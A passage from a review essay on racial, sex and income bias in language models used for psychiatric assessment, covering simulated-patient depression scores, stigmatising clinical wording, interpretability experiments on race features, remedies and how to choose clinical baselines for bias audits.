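| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | +4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | +3.77 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | +3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | +3.92 |
| Men | 2.50 | 6.57 | +4.07 |
| Women | 3.44 | 7.41 | +3.97 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | +5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | +3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | +2.75 |

Every group scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. The models put 18.2% of simulated people at or above the treatment threshold of 10, compared with 7.5% of adults in the survey. The share ranged from 9.4% with DeepSeek-V3 to 23.6% with Gemini-3-Flash.

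Most individual answers looked plausible, so a teacher who checked the cases one at a time would see little wrong. The DSM requires low mood or loss of interest for a diagnosis of major depression, and 97.3% of the simulated people who scored 10 or more had at least one of these symptoms on more than half the days. But none of the 14,400 simulated people in the comparison scored 20 or more, which indicates severe depression, whereas about 85 would have at the survey's rate. Trainees who practised only on these patients would therefore never see a severe case. The gap is partly due to the design, because repeating one short description of a group could never produce the full variety of real people.

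### How a racial gap disappeared

The models overestimated depression scores by different amounts for different groups, which changed the gaps between them. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults. The models overestimated White people's scores by 0.47 points more than Black people's, so in their estimates Black people scored slightly lower, by 0.13 points when calculated from unrounded figures. The errors for men and women were much closer to each other, so the gap between women and men shrank only from 0.94 points in the survey to 0.84 in the models' estimates.

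Averaged across the four models, the simulated racial gap was not significantly different from zero, and it passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.33 points, the size of the gap in the survey. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini scored Black people about 0.2 points higher than White people, while Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 scored them 0.4 and 0.6 points lower.

Keough warns that a fairness check based on such simulated patients could wrongly conclude that no racial disparity exists. This is a real risk when they are used in place of survey data. But the result does not clearly show that the models were wrong about race, because each simulated Black person had a White counterpart with the same income, whereas Black adults in the real population are poorer on average. The survey gap therefore includes an effect of income that the simulated gap excludes.

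The difference in income could matter a great deal, because people with low incomes scored 2.02 points higher in the survey than people with high incomes. If the share of people with low incomes were 16 percentage points higher in the Black population than in the White population, and the share with high incomes 16 percentage points lower, income alone would produce a gap of about 0.32 points. A fairer standard would be the survey gap between Black and White people with the same income, which might be close to zero or reversed, as in the study of people aged 54 to 65. Men and women differ less in household income, which may be one reason the gap between them remained.

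The simulation exaggerated the effect of income. Average depression scores for people with low and high incomes differed by 4.75 points, more than twice the gap in the survey. However, the simulated people with low incomes were also described as being on Medicaid, which covers many people with disabilities. When Keough limited the low-income survey group to respondents on Medicaid, its average rose from 4.25 to 5.52, and the simulated gap was then about 1.4 times the real one.

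The simulated people were described without symptoms, so the experiment measures what the models associate with a group, which may not predict how they diagnose patients. In the eating disorder study by McCalla and colleagues, other models diagnosed depression far more often in Black women than in White women when the case was ambiguous, which Keough's averages would not have predicted. The averages also cannot show whether a model would under-recognize depression in Black patients, as clinicians do, because that would require cases with known symptoms.

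### Old survey data, small models and changing answers

The survey data may overstate the models' errors, because depression has become more common since 2018. The average PHQ-8 score was 2.98 in the data Keough used and 3.97 in the 2021 to 2023 survey. Against the newer data, every group's error was about one point smaller, but none disappeared. Brody and Hughes put the share of people at or above the threshold at 13.1%, much closer to the models' 18.2%, though their figure includes teenagers, who have the highest rate.

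Part of the rise may have come from replacing interviewers with computer questionnaires in 2021, which makes it easier for people to admit to stigmatised symptoms. A different national survey, described in *Symptoms of Anxiety and Depression Among Adults* (2024), used the PHQ-8 in 2022 and found symptoms of depression in 21.4% of adults. In Keough's older data, 22.9% of adults scored 5 or more, the level at which symptoms count as at least mild. About 73% of the simulated people scored that high, a difference too large for the age of the data to explain.

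The prompt could explain some of it. It asked for answers typical of the population but also called each person a "Standardized Patient", a term for someone who plays a patient in medical training. A model could reasonably infer that the person was ill. Keough estimates that people visiting a primary care doctor average between 4.6 and 5.6 points, which would leave the models 1.4 to 2.4 points too high overall. That estimate relies on a reconstructed average that the original researchers did not publish.

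Keough reasonably chose small, cheap models because people who simulate thousands of patients are likely to use them, but all four were well behind the best models by December 2026. A more capable model might know the published survey averages better or follow the instruction to match them more closely, but the audit cannot show whether it would.

The models' answers also varied when the same prompt was run twice. The two answers placed the simulated person in different severity categories 35.4% of the time with the intake form and 32.2% with the first-person description, and on opposite sides of the treatment threshold about one time in five. This is a lot of random variation for a tool that assesses one patient, since a clinician who ran it once could easily have received a different answer.

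The same variation is less worrying in a simulated population, because the prompt gave only race, gender, income and relationship status, and real people who share those characteristics differ widely. Based on the survey's figures, two randomly chosen adults would fall into different severity categories about 38% of the time. Each average in the table combines many runs, so it varies much less than a single answer.

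In a smaller repeat of the experiment, setting the temperature to 0 cut the changes from 31.7% to 13.1%, though it had almost no effect on GLM-4.7. Where it did reduce them, it sometimes hid uncertainty, because a model whose answers had fallen on both sides of the threshold now gave only one answer, with no sign that the case was borderline.

### Guessing a patient's sex

Keough's simulation produced a gap between women and men close to the real one, but another test found a much stronger association between women and psychiatric illness. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, used 50 vignettes by clinicians from 44 medical specialties. They removed every reference to the patient's sex and asked four models to answer "male" or "female", repeating each case ten times. At a temperature of 0.5, all four models labelled the psychiatric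 patients female and the cardiology patients male every time.

Tsintsiper and colleagues point out that women with depression or anxiety outnumber men by only about 1.5 or 2 to 1. *Sex and depression*, based on an earlier US survey, similarly found that women were about 1.7 times as likely as men to have ever had a major depressive episode. A realistic set of patients would therefore be 60% to 67% female. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose "female" for only 36% of the vignettes overall, so a general preference for that answer cannot explain its choices in psychiatry.

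But a model could always answer "female" without expecting every psychiatric patient to be a woman. If two-thirds of such patients are women, that guess will be right most often. As in the eating disorder study, a low temperature also exaggerates a preference. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that gave "female" odds of two to one would choose it 80% of the time. That is still less than 100%, so the models either associated these patients with women more strongly than the real ratio warrants or were giving their best guess.

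The result is also based on very few cases. With 50 vignettes spread over 44 specialties, psychiatry probably had only one or two, and the details of a single vignette could have suggested a woman. Much of the models' apparent certainty also came from forcing them to choose. When they could abstain, GPT-4o-mini did so every time across all specialties, and the others did so in 58% to 84% of answers.

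In another experiment, the models listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each vignette. At the same temperature, between 58% and 78% of the pairs of lists differed by at least one diagnosis, depending on the model. Tsintsiper and colleagues attribute these differences to the patient's sex, but they did not measure how much the lists vary when a model is given the same vignette repeatedly. For GPT-4o-mini, the male and female lists overlapped much less as the temperature rose, so some of the differences were probably random.

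## How bias in clinical text could reach a model's answers, and what reduces it

A language model could pick up psychiatric bias from stereotypes in its training text, from clinical records, or from distorted statistics about who has which illness. Later training as an assistant could hide that bias or add a new one. The best evidence comes from experiments on models assessing a case, which show that changing the wording of a note, or the information about race or sex inside the model, changes the model's decisions. Evidence that a particular text caused a particular error is much weaker, partly because developers rarely disclose their training data.

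### Stereotypes in training text

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) measured associations between diseases and words for race and gender in text collections that developers often use for training. It compared these associations with GPT-4's output and with actual US disease rates. Because GPT-4's training text is secret, even a close match between its output and these collections could not prove that it learned a stereotype from them.

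Training separate models on different text is a better test. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on a new collection of healthcare text, containing 89 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with models trained on general web text. The models trained on healthcare text recommended opioids too often for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and too rarely for elderly patients. Those trained on web text showed different patterns. The choice of text therefore seems to affect which groups a model treats differently, but the patterns also varied with the model's design and were often unpredictable.

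*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten finished models for stereotypes. In one task, the models assigned words such as "adherent" and "resistant" to White or African American patients. GPT-4o scored 0.997 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (completely stereotyped). It almost always linked White patients with following medical advice and Black patients with ignoring it.

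Jia and colleagues also tested whether these associations predicted decisions about patients. They state in the abstract that stronger associations predicted discriminatory decisions, but the odds ratios in their results are below 1 (0.17 for race), so stronger associations predicted fewer discriminatory decisions. They suggest that an obvious stereotype triggers the models' safety training. A mistake in coding the answers could also have reversed the result.

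### Wording in clinical records

Clinical records could pass on bias through their diagnoses or their wording. If clinicians have diagnosed schizophrenia too often in Black patients, a model trained on those records could learn to do the same. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) describes how a model may learn from general text that "non-compliance" is related to "resist" and "violence". Like "anxious" in women's notes, such a word could distort a model's predictions about any group whose notes contain it more often. Adding more of that group's records would not help, because they would contain the same wording.

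The Mount Sinai study *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* measured the share of negative sentences in the first emergency psychiatric notes of 29,005 patients. Each patient had a main diagnosis of a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder, depression, bipolar disorder, anxiety or a trauma-related disorder. The researchers told Mistral, a small language model, to imagine being the patient and label each sentence negative, neutral or positive.

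Two of the researchers checked 30 sentences with each label. They agreed with 78% of Mistral's negative labels, and Mistral had found 70% of the sentences they considered negative. The neutral and positive labels were less reliable, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

On average, 28% of sentences in the notes of patients diagnosed with schizophrenia were negative, compared with 22% for the other patients. The study's odds ratio for the negative share alone was 1.80. Adjusting for race, sex, age, neighbourhood income and any history of trauma or substance use lowered it to 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.52).

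These figures are probably not true odds ratios, because the article's other statistics are consistent with a linear regression, which estimates differences in probability. If so, 1.80 means that a patient whose note had 10 percentage points more negative sentences was about 6 points more likely to have a schizophrenia diagnosis. After adjustment, the difference was about 3 points for White women, the reference group. The researchers call the share of negative sentences their strongest predictor, but adding it raised the variation explained by the regression only from 19% to 20%.

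Black patients were significantly more likely to have a schizophrenia diagnosis before the researchers added the share of negative sentences to the model, but not afterwards. The researchers also allowed the effect of negative wording to vary by race, and it was stronger for Black patients. In such a model, the remaining race estimate applies only to patients with no negative sentences, so its loss of significance doesn't show that negative wording explains the racial disparity.

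The averages also suggest that wording explains little of the racial gap in schizophrenia diagnoses. In this sample, 36% of Black patients and 21% of White patients had a schizophrenia diagnosis. Judging by the published variance figures, the two groups' shares of negative sentences differed by less than 2 percentage points, which would account for about 1 point of that 15-point gap.

Negative wording can also reflect severe symptoms rather than bias. A patient who has attacked someone will probably have a negative note, however fair the doctor is. The researchers consider severe symptoms a less likely explanation because Mistral refused to label some of the most explicit sentences. But fewer than 1% of all sentences initially lacked a usable label, for any reason, so refusals cannot have removed much of the effect of severe symptoms. A doctor who already suspects schizophrenia may also describe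 the patient more negatively. Whatever the cause, a model trained on these notes could learn to treat negative wording as a sign of schizophrenia, especially in Black patients.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence in *Artificial Intolerance* that models respond to such wording. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They replaced up to 21 neutral passages with ones that doubted, blamed or demeaned the patient, but kept vital signs and laboratory results the same. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it.

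All nine models chose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence was enough to change decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. However, some replacements changed more than the tone. For example, "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", which also changes how often the patient uses more than prescribed.

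None of the four conditions is psychiatric, but sickle cell disease shows how wording could create a racial disparity. Most US patients with the disease are Black, and clinicians often wrongly suspect them of seeking drugs.

Models now also draft clinical notes. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared AI drafts of 66,297 note sections with the versions that clinicians finalised. A keyword search found stigmatising language in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions, so clinicians added more than they removed. Such a search may count words that are accurate in context. If future models are trained on these notes, they will learn from the wording of both clinicians and earlier models.

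### Learned base rates

A model could also make biased diagnoses because it learned a false base rate. Suppose that among both Black and White patients with a certain ambiguous set of symptoms, 30% have schizophrenia and the rest have a mood disorder. But in the records the model learned from, the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis are 2.4 times as high for Black patients as for White patients.

The true odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the model learns these odds for White patients, it will learn odds of 0.43 × 2.4 = 1.03 for Black patients, a probability of 51%. The evidence in a particular case then multiplies these odds. For example, evidence that favours a mood disorder by 50 to 1 divides the odds of schizophrenia by 50. The table shows the model's estimated probability of schizophrenia.

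| Evidence in the case | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Favours neither diagnosis | 30% | 51% |
| 3 to 1 for schizophrenia | 56% | 76% |
| 50 to 1 for a mood disorder | 1% | 2% |

If the model must give one diagnosis, its answers differ by race only in the first row, where it diagnoses a mood disorder in the White patient and schizophrenia in the Black patient. The answers differ when the evidence is between roughly neutral and 2.3 to 1 in favour of schizophrenia. A false base rate could therefore affect many ambiguous cases and almost no clear ones. McCalla and colleagues found this pattern for race and anorexia.

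If clinicians accepted these answers and entered them in patients' records, a later model could learn an even larger odds ratio. But part of the odds ratio may reflect a real difference in illness, as the household survey suggests, so developers would need an outside source for the true base rates.

Models associate illnesses with demographic groups, often too strongly. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, prompted OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write patient cases. Women made up 94% of its patients with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 76% of real US patients. Asian people made up 74% of its patients with hepatitis B, compared with about 21% in reality. These figures may partly reflect a tendency to write about the most typical patient every time.

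### Identity inferred from other details

Leaving race out of a note does not necessarily conceal it. Ahsan and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models could identify patients' race from clinical notes even after researchers had removed every explicit mention.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) examined two of Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder. This tool separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. The researchers searched for the feature that best distinguished hospital discharge summaries of Black patients from those of White patients.

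That feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When one Black patient and one White patient were chosen at random, the feature was stronger in the Black patient's summary 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one (chance is 50%). Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, though those mentions could explain part of the result if most were in Black patients' summaries.

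The way someone writes can also suggest their race. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites research that found hidden bias in language models against speakers of African American English. A chatbot could therefore respond to a user's race even if the user hasn't mentioned it, but that research does not establish an effect on psychiatric diagnosis.

### Changing race and sex inside a model

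Finding information about race inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. To test whether a model relies on such information, Ahsan and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one prompt into another. When they inserted OLMo's activity from processing "The patient is Male" while the model was writing about a patient with multiple sclerosis, the patient in the text became a man.

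Changing a single middle layer was enough to alter gender in every case once the researchers amplified the activity they inserted. Race was more spread out across the model and harder to change.

They then tested whether these changes affected judgements about depression, using 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety. For the gender test, they replaced words that revealed gender. They inserted activity for one identity at a time into OLMo and asked it whether the patient was at risk of depression. OLMo answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for female than for male patients, and 8.25 points more often for Black than for White patients. When they stated the identity in words instead, the differences were 3.6 and 4.3 points.

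The gender difference is in the same direction as the one in clinicians' diagnoses, but the racial difference is not, since clinicians seem to under-recognise depression in Black patients. The racial effect also varied considerably across four wordings of the question, with a reported spread of ±5.8 points. OLMo is one small model, so others may store and use this information differently.

Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature linked with Black patients and asked the Gemma models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features linked with White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

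The increases are large partly because Ahsan and Wallace chose a strength that produced many "yes" answers without making the text incoherent. But the increases still show that the feature can cause a racist judgement, not merely accompany one. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason, so a clinician who checked the explanations would not have found the problem.

### Training that responds to stated labels

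The training that makes a model a safe assistant is often called alignment. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after this training. Both versions had learned from the same initial text, so the comparison isolates the effect of alignment.

When the researchers asked the model directly whether Black people were linked with negative traits, guilt or weapons, alignment cut the model's rate of agreement from 49.6% to 8.1%. They also had the model match the words "black" and "white" with positive or negative items. Alignment increased the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative items from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with 50% for unbiased answers.

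Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model tended to interpret "black" as a colour when the context was unclear. They suggest that it therefore failed to activate its safeguards against racism. However, the result was almost the same, at 93.6%, when the prompt explicitly referred to colours. Some of the apparent racial bias may therefore come from ordinary colour symbolism, in which black often stands for something bad.

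When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model gave the stereotyped answer 38.5% of the time, below an even split. In this experiment, names were enough for the model to guard against bias, without the prompt stating a patient's race. The order of the options could also explain why GPT-4o responded differently to names and gender words in the ADHD experiment. There is good evidence that alignment changes how models respond to identity, but not that it consistently makes them treat labels more carefully than names.

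### Remedies tested only for accuracy

When GPT-4o gave patients of colour antisocial or disruptive diagnoses, it often added them to otherwise correct answers. A method that removes unsupported diagnoses could therefore reduce bias as well as error, but two promising methods have been tested only for accuracy.

PsyPost reports that researchers at the University of California San Francisco converted expert decision trees, which rule disorders in or out step by step, into yes-or-no questions. A model answered these questions about a case, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough, and its answers led to a diagnosis. The share of the model's diagnoses that were correct rose from about 40% to 65%, while the share of the reference diagnoses that it found fell from about 77% to 71%.

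Like structured interviews, decision trees still allow biased judgement about each symptom, but they can require the model to consider mood symptoms, which clinicians more often leave out of Black patients' assessments. Running counterfactual pairs through a tree would also help researchers locate a bias by showing which question first produced different answers.

*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, compared two ordinary models with two reasoning models on 106 cases from a DSM-5-TR casebook. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before answering. The study also tested a self-check, in which each model reviewed its proposed diagnoses two at a time to determine whether the patient needed both.

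Reasoning and self-checking each significantly increased the share of diagnoses that were correct, without significantly changing how many of the reference diagnoses the models found. The self-check helped weaker models most. It removed 54 wrong diagnoses and a net 3 correct ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, but 8 wrong diagnoses and 9 correct ones from those of OpenAI's o3-pro, the most accurate model.

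Self-checking could even make some biases worse. A false base rate has the most influence on decisions like whether depression or schizophrenia better explains an ambiguous case.

Further training can also improve psychiatric assessments. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model by having it interview simulated patients and rewarding good interviews. Psychiatrists then played patients in 60 pairs of text conversations, one with the trained model and one with the original. Other psychiatrists, who did not know which model they were judging, rated the list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68.3% of conversations with the trained model and 33.3% of those with the original.

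The trained model took a median of 60 turns per conversation, compared with 8 for the original. Longer interviews could reduce bias by making ambiguous cases clearer. But the main results are overall ratings, which do not show whether the improvement was equal across race and sex. Stereotyped simulated patients could also mislead a model in training, as they could a human trainee.

### Remedies tested for bias

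Reasoning models still write stereotyped patient cases. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) used two such models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to generate 36,000 cases of 18 medical conditions, then compared the patients with US disease statistics. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1.

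Earlier research found a median excess of 15 points with GPT-4, which does not use this kind of reasoning. The studies did not test the models side by side, so reasoning may not have caused the increase. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned that diseases were more common in certain groups but did not use actual rates. Reasoning may have reinforced a stereotype by bringing in who typically has the disease. But the experiment measured how models invent patients, not how they diagnose them.

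In Huang's experiment, reasoning partly reduced the effect of stigmatising language on treatment decisions. Having the models rewrite the notes in neutral language before deciding worked less well, even when the prompt defined doubt, blame and demeaning language.

Removing the patient's identity from the prompt is simpler, and research on people gives it some support. Loring and Powell's psychiatrists were most accurate when they did not know the patient's race or sex. But a counterfactual pair cannot test this remedy, because removing the identity makes its two copies identical, and any difference in the answers would be noise. Real notes would still contain other clues to race, as well as words such as "anxious" or "non-compliant" that may reflect a clinician's bias. Removing sex or age can also remove medically useful information.

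Another option is to leave the identity in and tell the model not to use it. Ahsan and Wallace added the instruction "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" to five combinations of model and clinical task. The instruction significantly reduced the difference between Black and White patients in four of them. In the fifth, which concerned cocaine abuse, the model overcorrected and became more likely to answer yes for White patients.

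Jia and colleagues tested a similar instruction on word associations. It lowered GPT-4o's average bias score by 0.26 and DeepSeek-V3's by 0.24, though the second reduction was not statistically significant. Having GPT-4o review and correct DeepSeek-V3's answers reduced the score by 0.47. Review by a second model may therefore reduce bias more than an instruction alone, but these tests did not involve diagnoses.

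Training on medical text does not seem to make models more neutral. In *CLINIC* (2025), models filled in missing words in sentences about healthcare, and medical models used gender-neutral words such as "they" less often than other models did. Choosing "he" or "she" is only weak evidence of bias, because either can be appropriate in a sentence.

Researchers have also tried to remove racial information from inside a model. When Ahsan and Wallace switched off the feature linked with Black patients, the share of Black people in the cocaine abuse cases invented by the smaller Gemma model fell from 88% to 46%. Instructing the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. But on tasks that used patients' notes or detailed medical scenarios, switching off several race-related features had almost no effect.

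Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in these harder tasks, information about race may be mixed with information about illness. The feature linked with Black patients also responds to high blood pressure in pregnancy, which is more common among Black women. Removing everything that reveals race could therefore remove information about symptoms and risks that the model needs to diagnose accurately.

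## How to test a model against clinical baselines

To tell whether a remedy has reduced a model's bias, researchers need a baseline to compare the model's answers with. They have used five kinds of clinical baseline. Each tests something different, so a model can do well against one and badly against another.

### Five baselines

| Baseline | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer for a reference identity | Whether the patient's identity changes the answer | It does not show which answer is right |
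| Expert diagnoses of written cases | Whether the model makes more mistakes for one group | The experts may be biased, or the model may already know the published answers |
| Clinicians' answers to the same vignettes | Whether the model is more or less biased than clinicians | Clinicians' answers may themselves be wrong |
| Structured interviews of real patients | Whether the model recognises illness equally well in each group | Interviewers still use judgement, and illness may be more common in one group |
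| Population surveys | Whether the model has learned accurate base rates | Most surveys measure symptoms rather than diagnoses, and they go out of date |

Comparing a model's answers for different patients is cheap because no clinicians have to be hired. Young and Matthews used a White man as the reference for every other patient. For *CLIMB*, an early benchmark of clinical bias, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) similarly started with 199 hospital records of White men covered by neither Medicare nor Medicaid, whom they regarded as the most privileged group. They then changed the patient's sex, ethnicity or insurance.

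The choice of reference group can affect which biases a test appears to find. If White men are the reference group, and a model overdiagnoses depression in them but diagnoses everyone else correctly, it will appear to underdiagnose every other group. Adding a version with no stated identity helps only if the model treats it as neutral. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to guess the race of users whose messages gave no clue to it. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed White nearly every time, while GPT-5.2 tended to answer "Unknown".

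Expert diagnoses add a standard for judging whether a model is correct. Zhang and colleagues used the diagnoses in the hospital's records and measured whether a model found fewer of them when the patient's identity changed. They report small but steady changes in every model. Their score counts only missed diagnoses, so a model could add an unsupported diagnosis of conduct disorder for every Black patient without lowering its score.

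Population surveys describe groups. Comparing a model with them can show that it overestimates depression among people with low incomes, as in Keough's simulation, but not whether it will miss depression in a particular person.

Researchers often say little about where their standard comes from. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, by Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, reviewed 201 studies that used language models to detect mental health conditions in text, mostly depression in social media posts. Only 45 (22%) mentioned any problem of bias or clinical usefulness connected with how they defined the condition, and only 76 had an author with a medical affiliation.

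### When the baseline has the same bias

Comparing a model's diagnoses with clinicians' diagnoses can give a misleading measure of the model's bias if the clinicians were themselves biased. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 White patients all have a mood disorder with psychotic symptoms, but their clinicians have recorded schizophrenia for 30 of the Black patients and 10 of the White ones. A model that diagnoses all 200 correctly will agree with the records for 70% of Black patients and 90% of White patients, so it will seem to perform worse for Black patients. A model that copies all the clinicians' errors will score 100% for both groups and seem unbiased.

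Using clinical guidelines instead of records may not avoid this problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues plan to derive a range of acceptable decisions for each case from published rules, then count how often changing the patient's identity shifts the model's decision within that range. They acknowledge that the rules come from the same health system whose disparities they want to study. A model that undertreats everyone equally could stay within the range and show no disparity. The measure would also miss the most serious kind of bias, in which changing the patient's identity turns an acceptable decision into an unacceptable one.

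Adding more experts doesn't correct a bias they share. In Loring and Powell's experiment, both Black and White psychiatrists chose paranoid schizophrenia more often for Black patients. Hiding the patient's race from the experts is a better safeguard, but they also need a transcript or recording of the patient's own answers. Clinicians' notes on Black patients more often leave out mood symptoms, so an expert who reads only the notes could reach the wrong diagnosis even without knowing the patient's race.

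### When a base rate is a good reason for a different answer

Some differences in diagnosis between groups are medically correct. The version of the ICD that Zhang and colleagues used has 94,739 codes at its most detailed level, of which 3,116 apply only to women and 529 only to men. They analysed these codes separately, since a model should not suggest tuberculosis of the cervix for a man. They made no similar list for ethnicity because they found too little sound evidence linking particular diagnoses to particular ethnic groups.

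If depression is twice as common in women, a model that rates it slightly more likely in a woman than in a man with the same vague symptoms is not obviously biased. But the base rate has to come from evidence that does not depend on the diagnoses suspected of bias, and it has to apply to people like the patient. The household survey that found more schizophrenia-spectrum disorder among Black adults is a poor guide to diagnosing people who are severely depressed and hear voices, because most of them may have a mood disorder whatever their race.

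Even in an ambiguous case, another question to the patient may be more useful than a base rate. If nobody has asked whether a patient hears voices only during episodes of depression, the model should suggest asking, because the clinician will learn more about this patient from the answer than from any statistic about their group.

Even when evidence supports a difference between groups, a model can exaggerate it. Suppose careful follow-up of patients with the same ambiguous symptoms finds schizophrenia in 35% of the Black patients and 30% of the White patients. If a model estimates these probabilities as 51% and 30%, its gap is 21 percentage points, but the evidence supports a gap of only 5. Researchers can detect this exaggeration only if they ask the model for probabilities instead of a single diagnosis.

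### Models and professionals judging the same cases

*Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, 2025) tested for a form of diagnostic overshadowing in which a history of trauma distracts from a patient's actual symptoms. In the original experiment, 232 mental health professionals each read two short cases, one of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and one of substance use disorder. One of the two patients had been through a serious car accident or a sexual assault, but only after the symptoms began. Neither case contained enough evidence for a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

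In January 2025, the researchers gave the same material to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3, repeating each version 20 times. The table shows how often each group chose the correct main diagnosis when the case included a trauma.

| Case | Professionals | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OCD, car accident | 64% | 100% |
| OCD, sexual assault | 46% | 91% |
| Substance use, car accident | 93% | 100% |
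| Substance use, sexual assault | 84% | 99% |

The models did better in every row and averaged 91%, but they differed widely. Three never made a mistake. Llama 3 chose PTSD in 15 of its 40 answers (38%) about the patient with OCD who had been assaulted, close to the 42% of professionals who did so.

The models also seem more biased when the outcome is a rating. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood of PTSD between 1.0 and 1.5 on average without a trauma, and between 5.1 and 6.2 after a sexual assault. For the OCD patient who had been assaulted, the professionals' average was 5.8 and the models' was 5.7. Some increase is reasonable, because PTSD requires a traumatic event, but these patients lacked the symptoms to justify such high ratings. Asking for a single diagnosis hid this bias, although it may have exaggerated one in the eating disorder study by McCalla and colleagues. A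 chatbot that listed several possible diagnoses might well have told the patient that PTSD was likely.

Another weakness of the comparison with professionals is that it uses only the cases with a trauma, so it mixes the effect of the trauma with general accuracy. A professional who would have missed OCD even without the trauma counts as biased. A better comparison would measure how much each group's answers changed when the trauma was added.

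The study also uses very few cases. Each row of the table is based on one story with a male and a female version, so the models' 160 answers show how consistently they judged that story, not how they would judge others. The researchers varied the patient's sex but analysed only the effect of trauma. The study shows how to compare models with clinicians but provides no evidence about bias by race or sex.

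### Accuracy by race in a screening study

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on interviews with real people instead of vignettes. In the transcripts, 555 adults talked about stressful experiences, and the interviewers did not ask directly about symptoms. The researchers asked the models whether each person had an anxiety disorder, depression, PTSD or any current mental disorder.

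The reference diagnoses came from a separate interview, the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, conducted by clinicians with master's degrees. This is a better standard than ordinary hospital records because everyone answered the same core questions. Agreement between interviewers was also high, but interviewers can agree because they share a bias. Structured interviews have not removed the racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnoses.

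Accuracy did not differ consistently between White and non-White participants. For anxiety, DeepSeek was correct for 63% of White participants and 48% of non-White participants, while GPT-4.1 Mini was correct for 71% of each group. For the presence of any mental disorder, three of the five models were slightly more accurate for non-White participants.

These figures are only descriptive. About 22% of the sample, or roughly 123 people, was non-White, so even the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Combining all non-White participants could also hide opposite errors in different groups, such as Black and Asian people. Some participants seem to be missing from the comparison. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy for any disorder was 57% overall but 56% for White and 52% for non-White participants, which is impossible if everyone belongs to one of the two groups.

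Accuracy is a poor measure here. Since 14.6% of the participants had depression, a program that always answered "No" would have been right 85.4% of the time, and the best model scored 86%. For anxiety, always answering "No" would have scored 73%, compared with 72% for the best model.

Accuracy can also differ between groups even when the model treats them identically. A model that recognises 40% of people with depression and correctly clears 95% of people without it will be right 89.5% of the time in a group where 10% are depressed, but only 81.3% of the time in a group where 25% are. Zhu and colleagues found that all five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women, which could have happened because fewer of the men were depressed. To separate bias from base rates, researchers should report for each group the share of ill people the model recognised (its sensitivity)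 and the share of people without the illness it cleared (its specificity).

### Choosing cases and identities

An audit should begin with a mixture of clear and ambiguous cases, because a bias may appear only in the ambiguous ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues had one model make six decisions about each of 16 cases, and repeated each decision ten times. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model gave the same answer every time. Almost any bias would be easier to see in the other 21, where its answers varied. Clinicians should check that the ambiguous cases are truly ambiguous, and not just missing a detail without which every answer is a guess.

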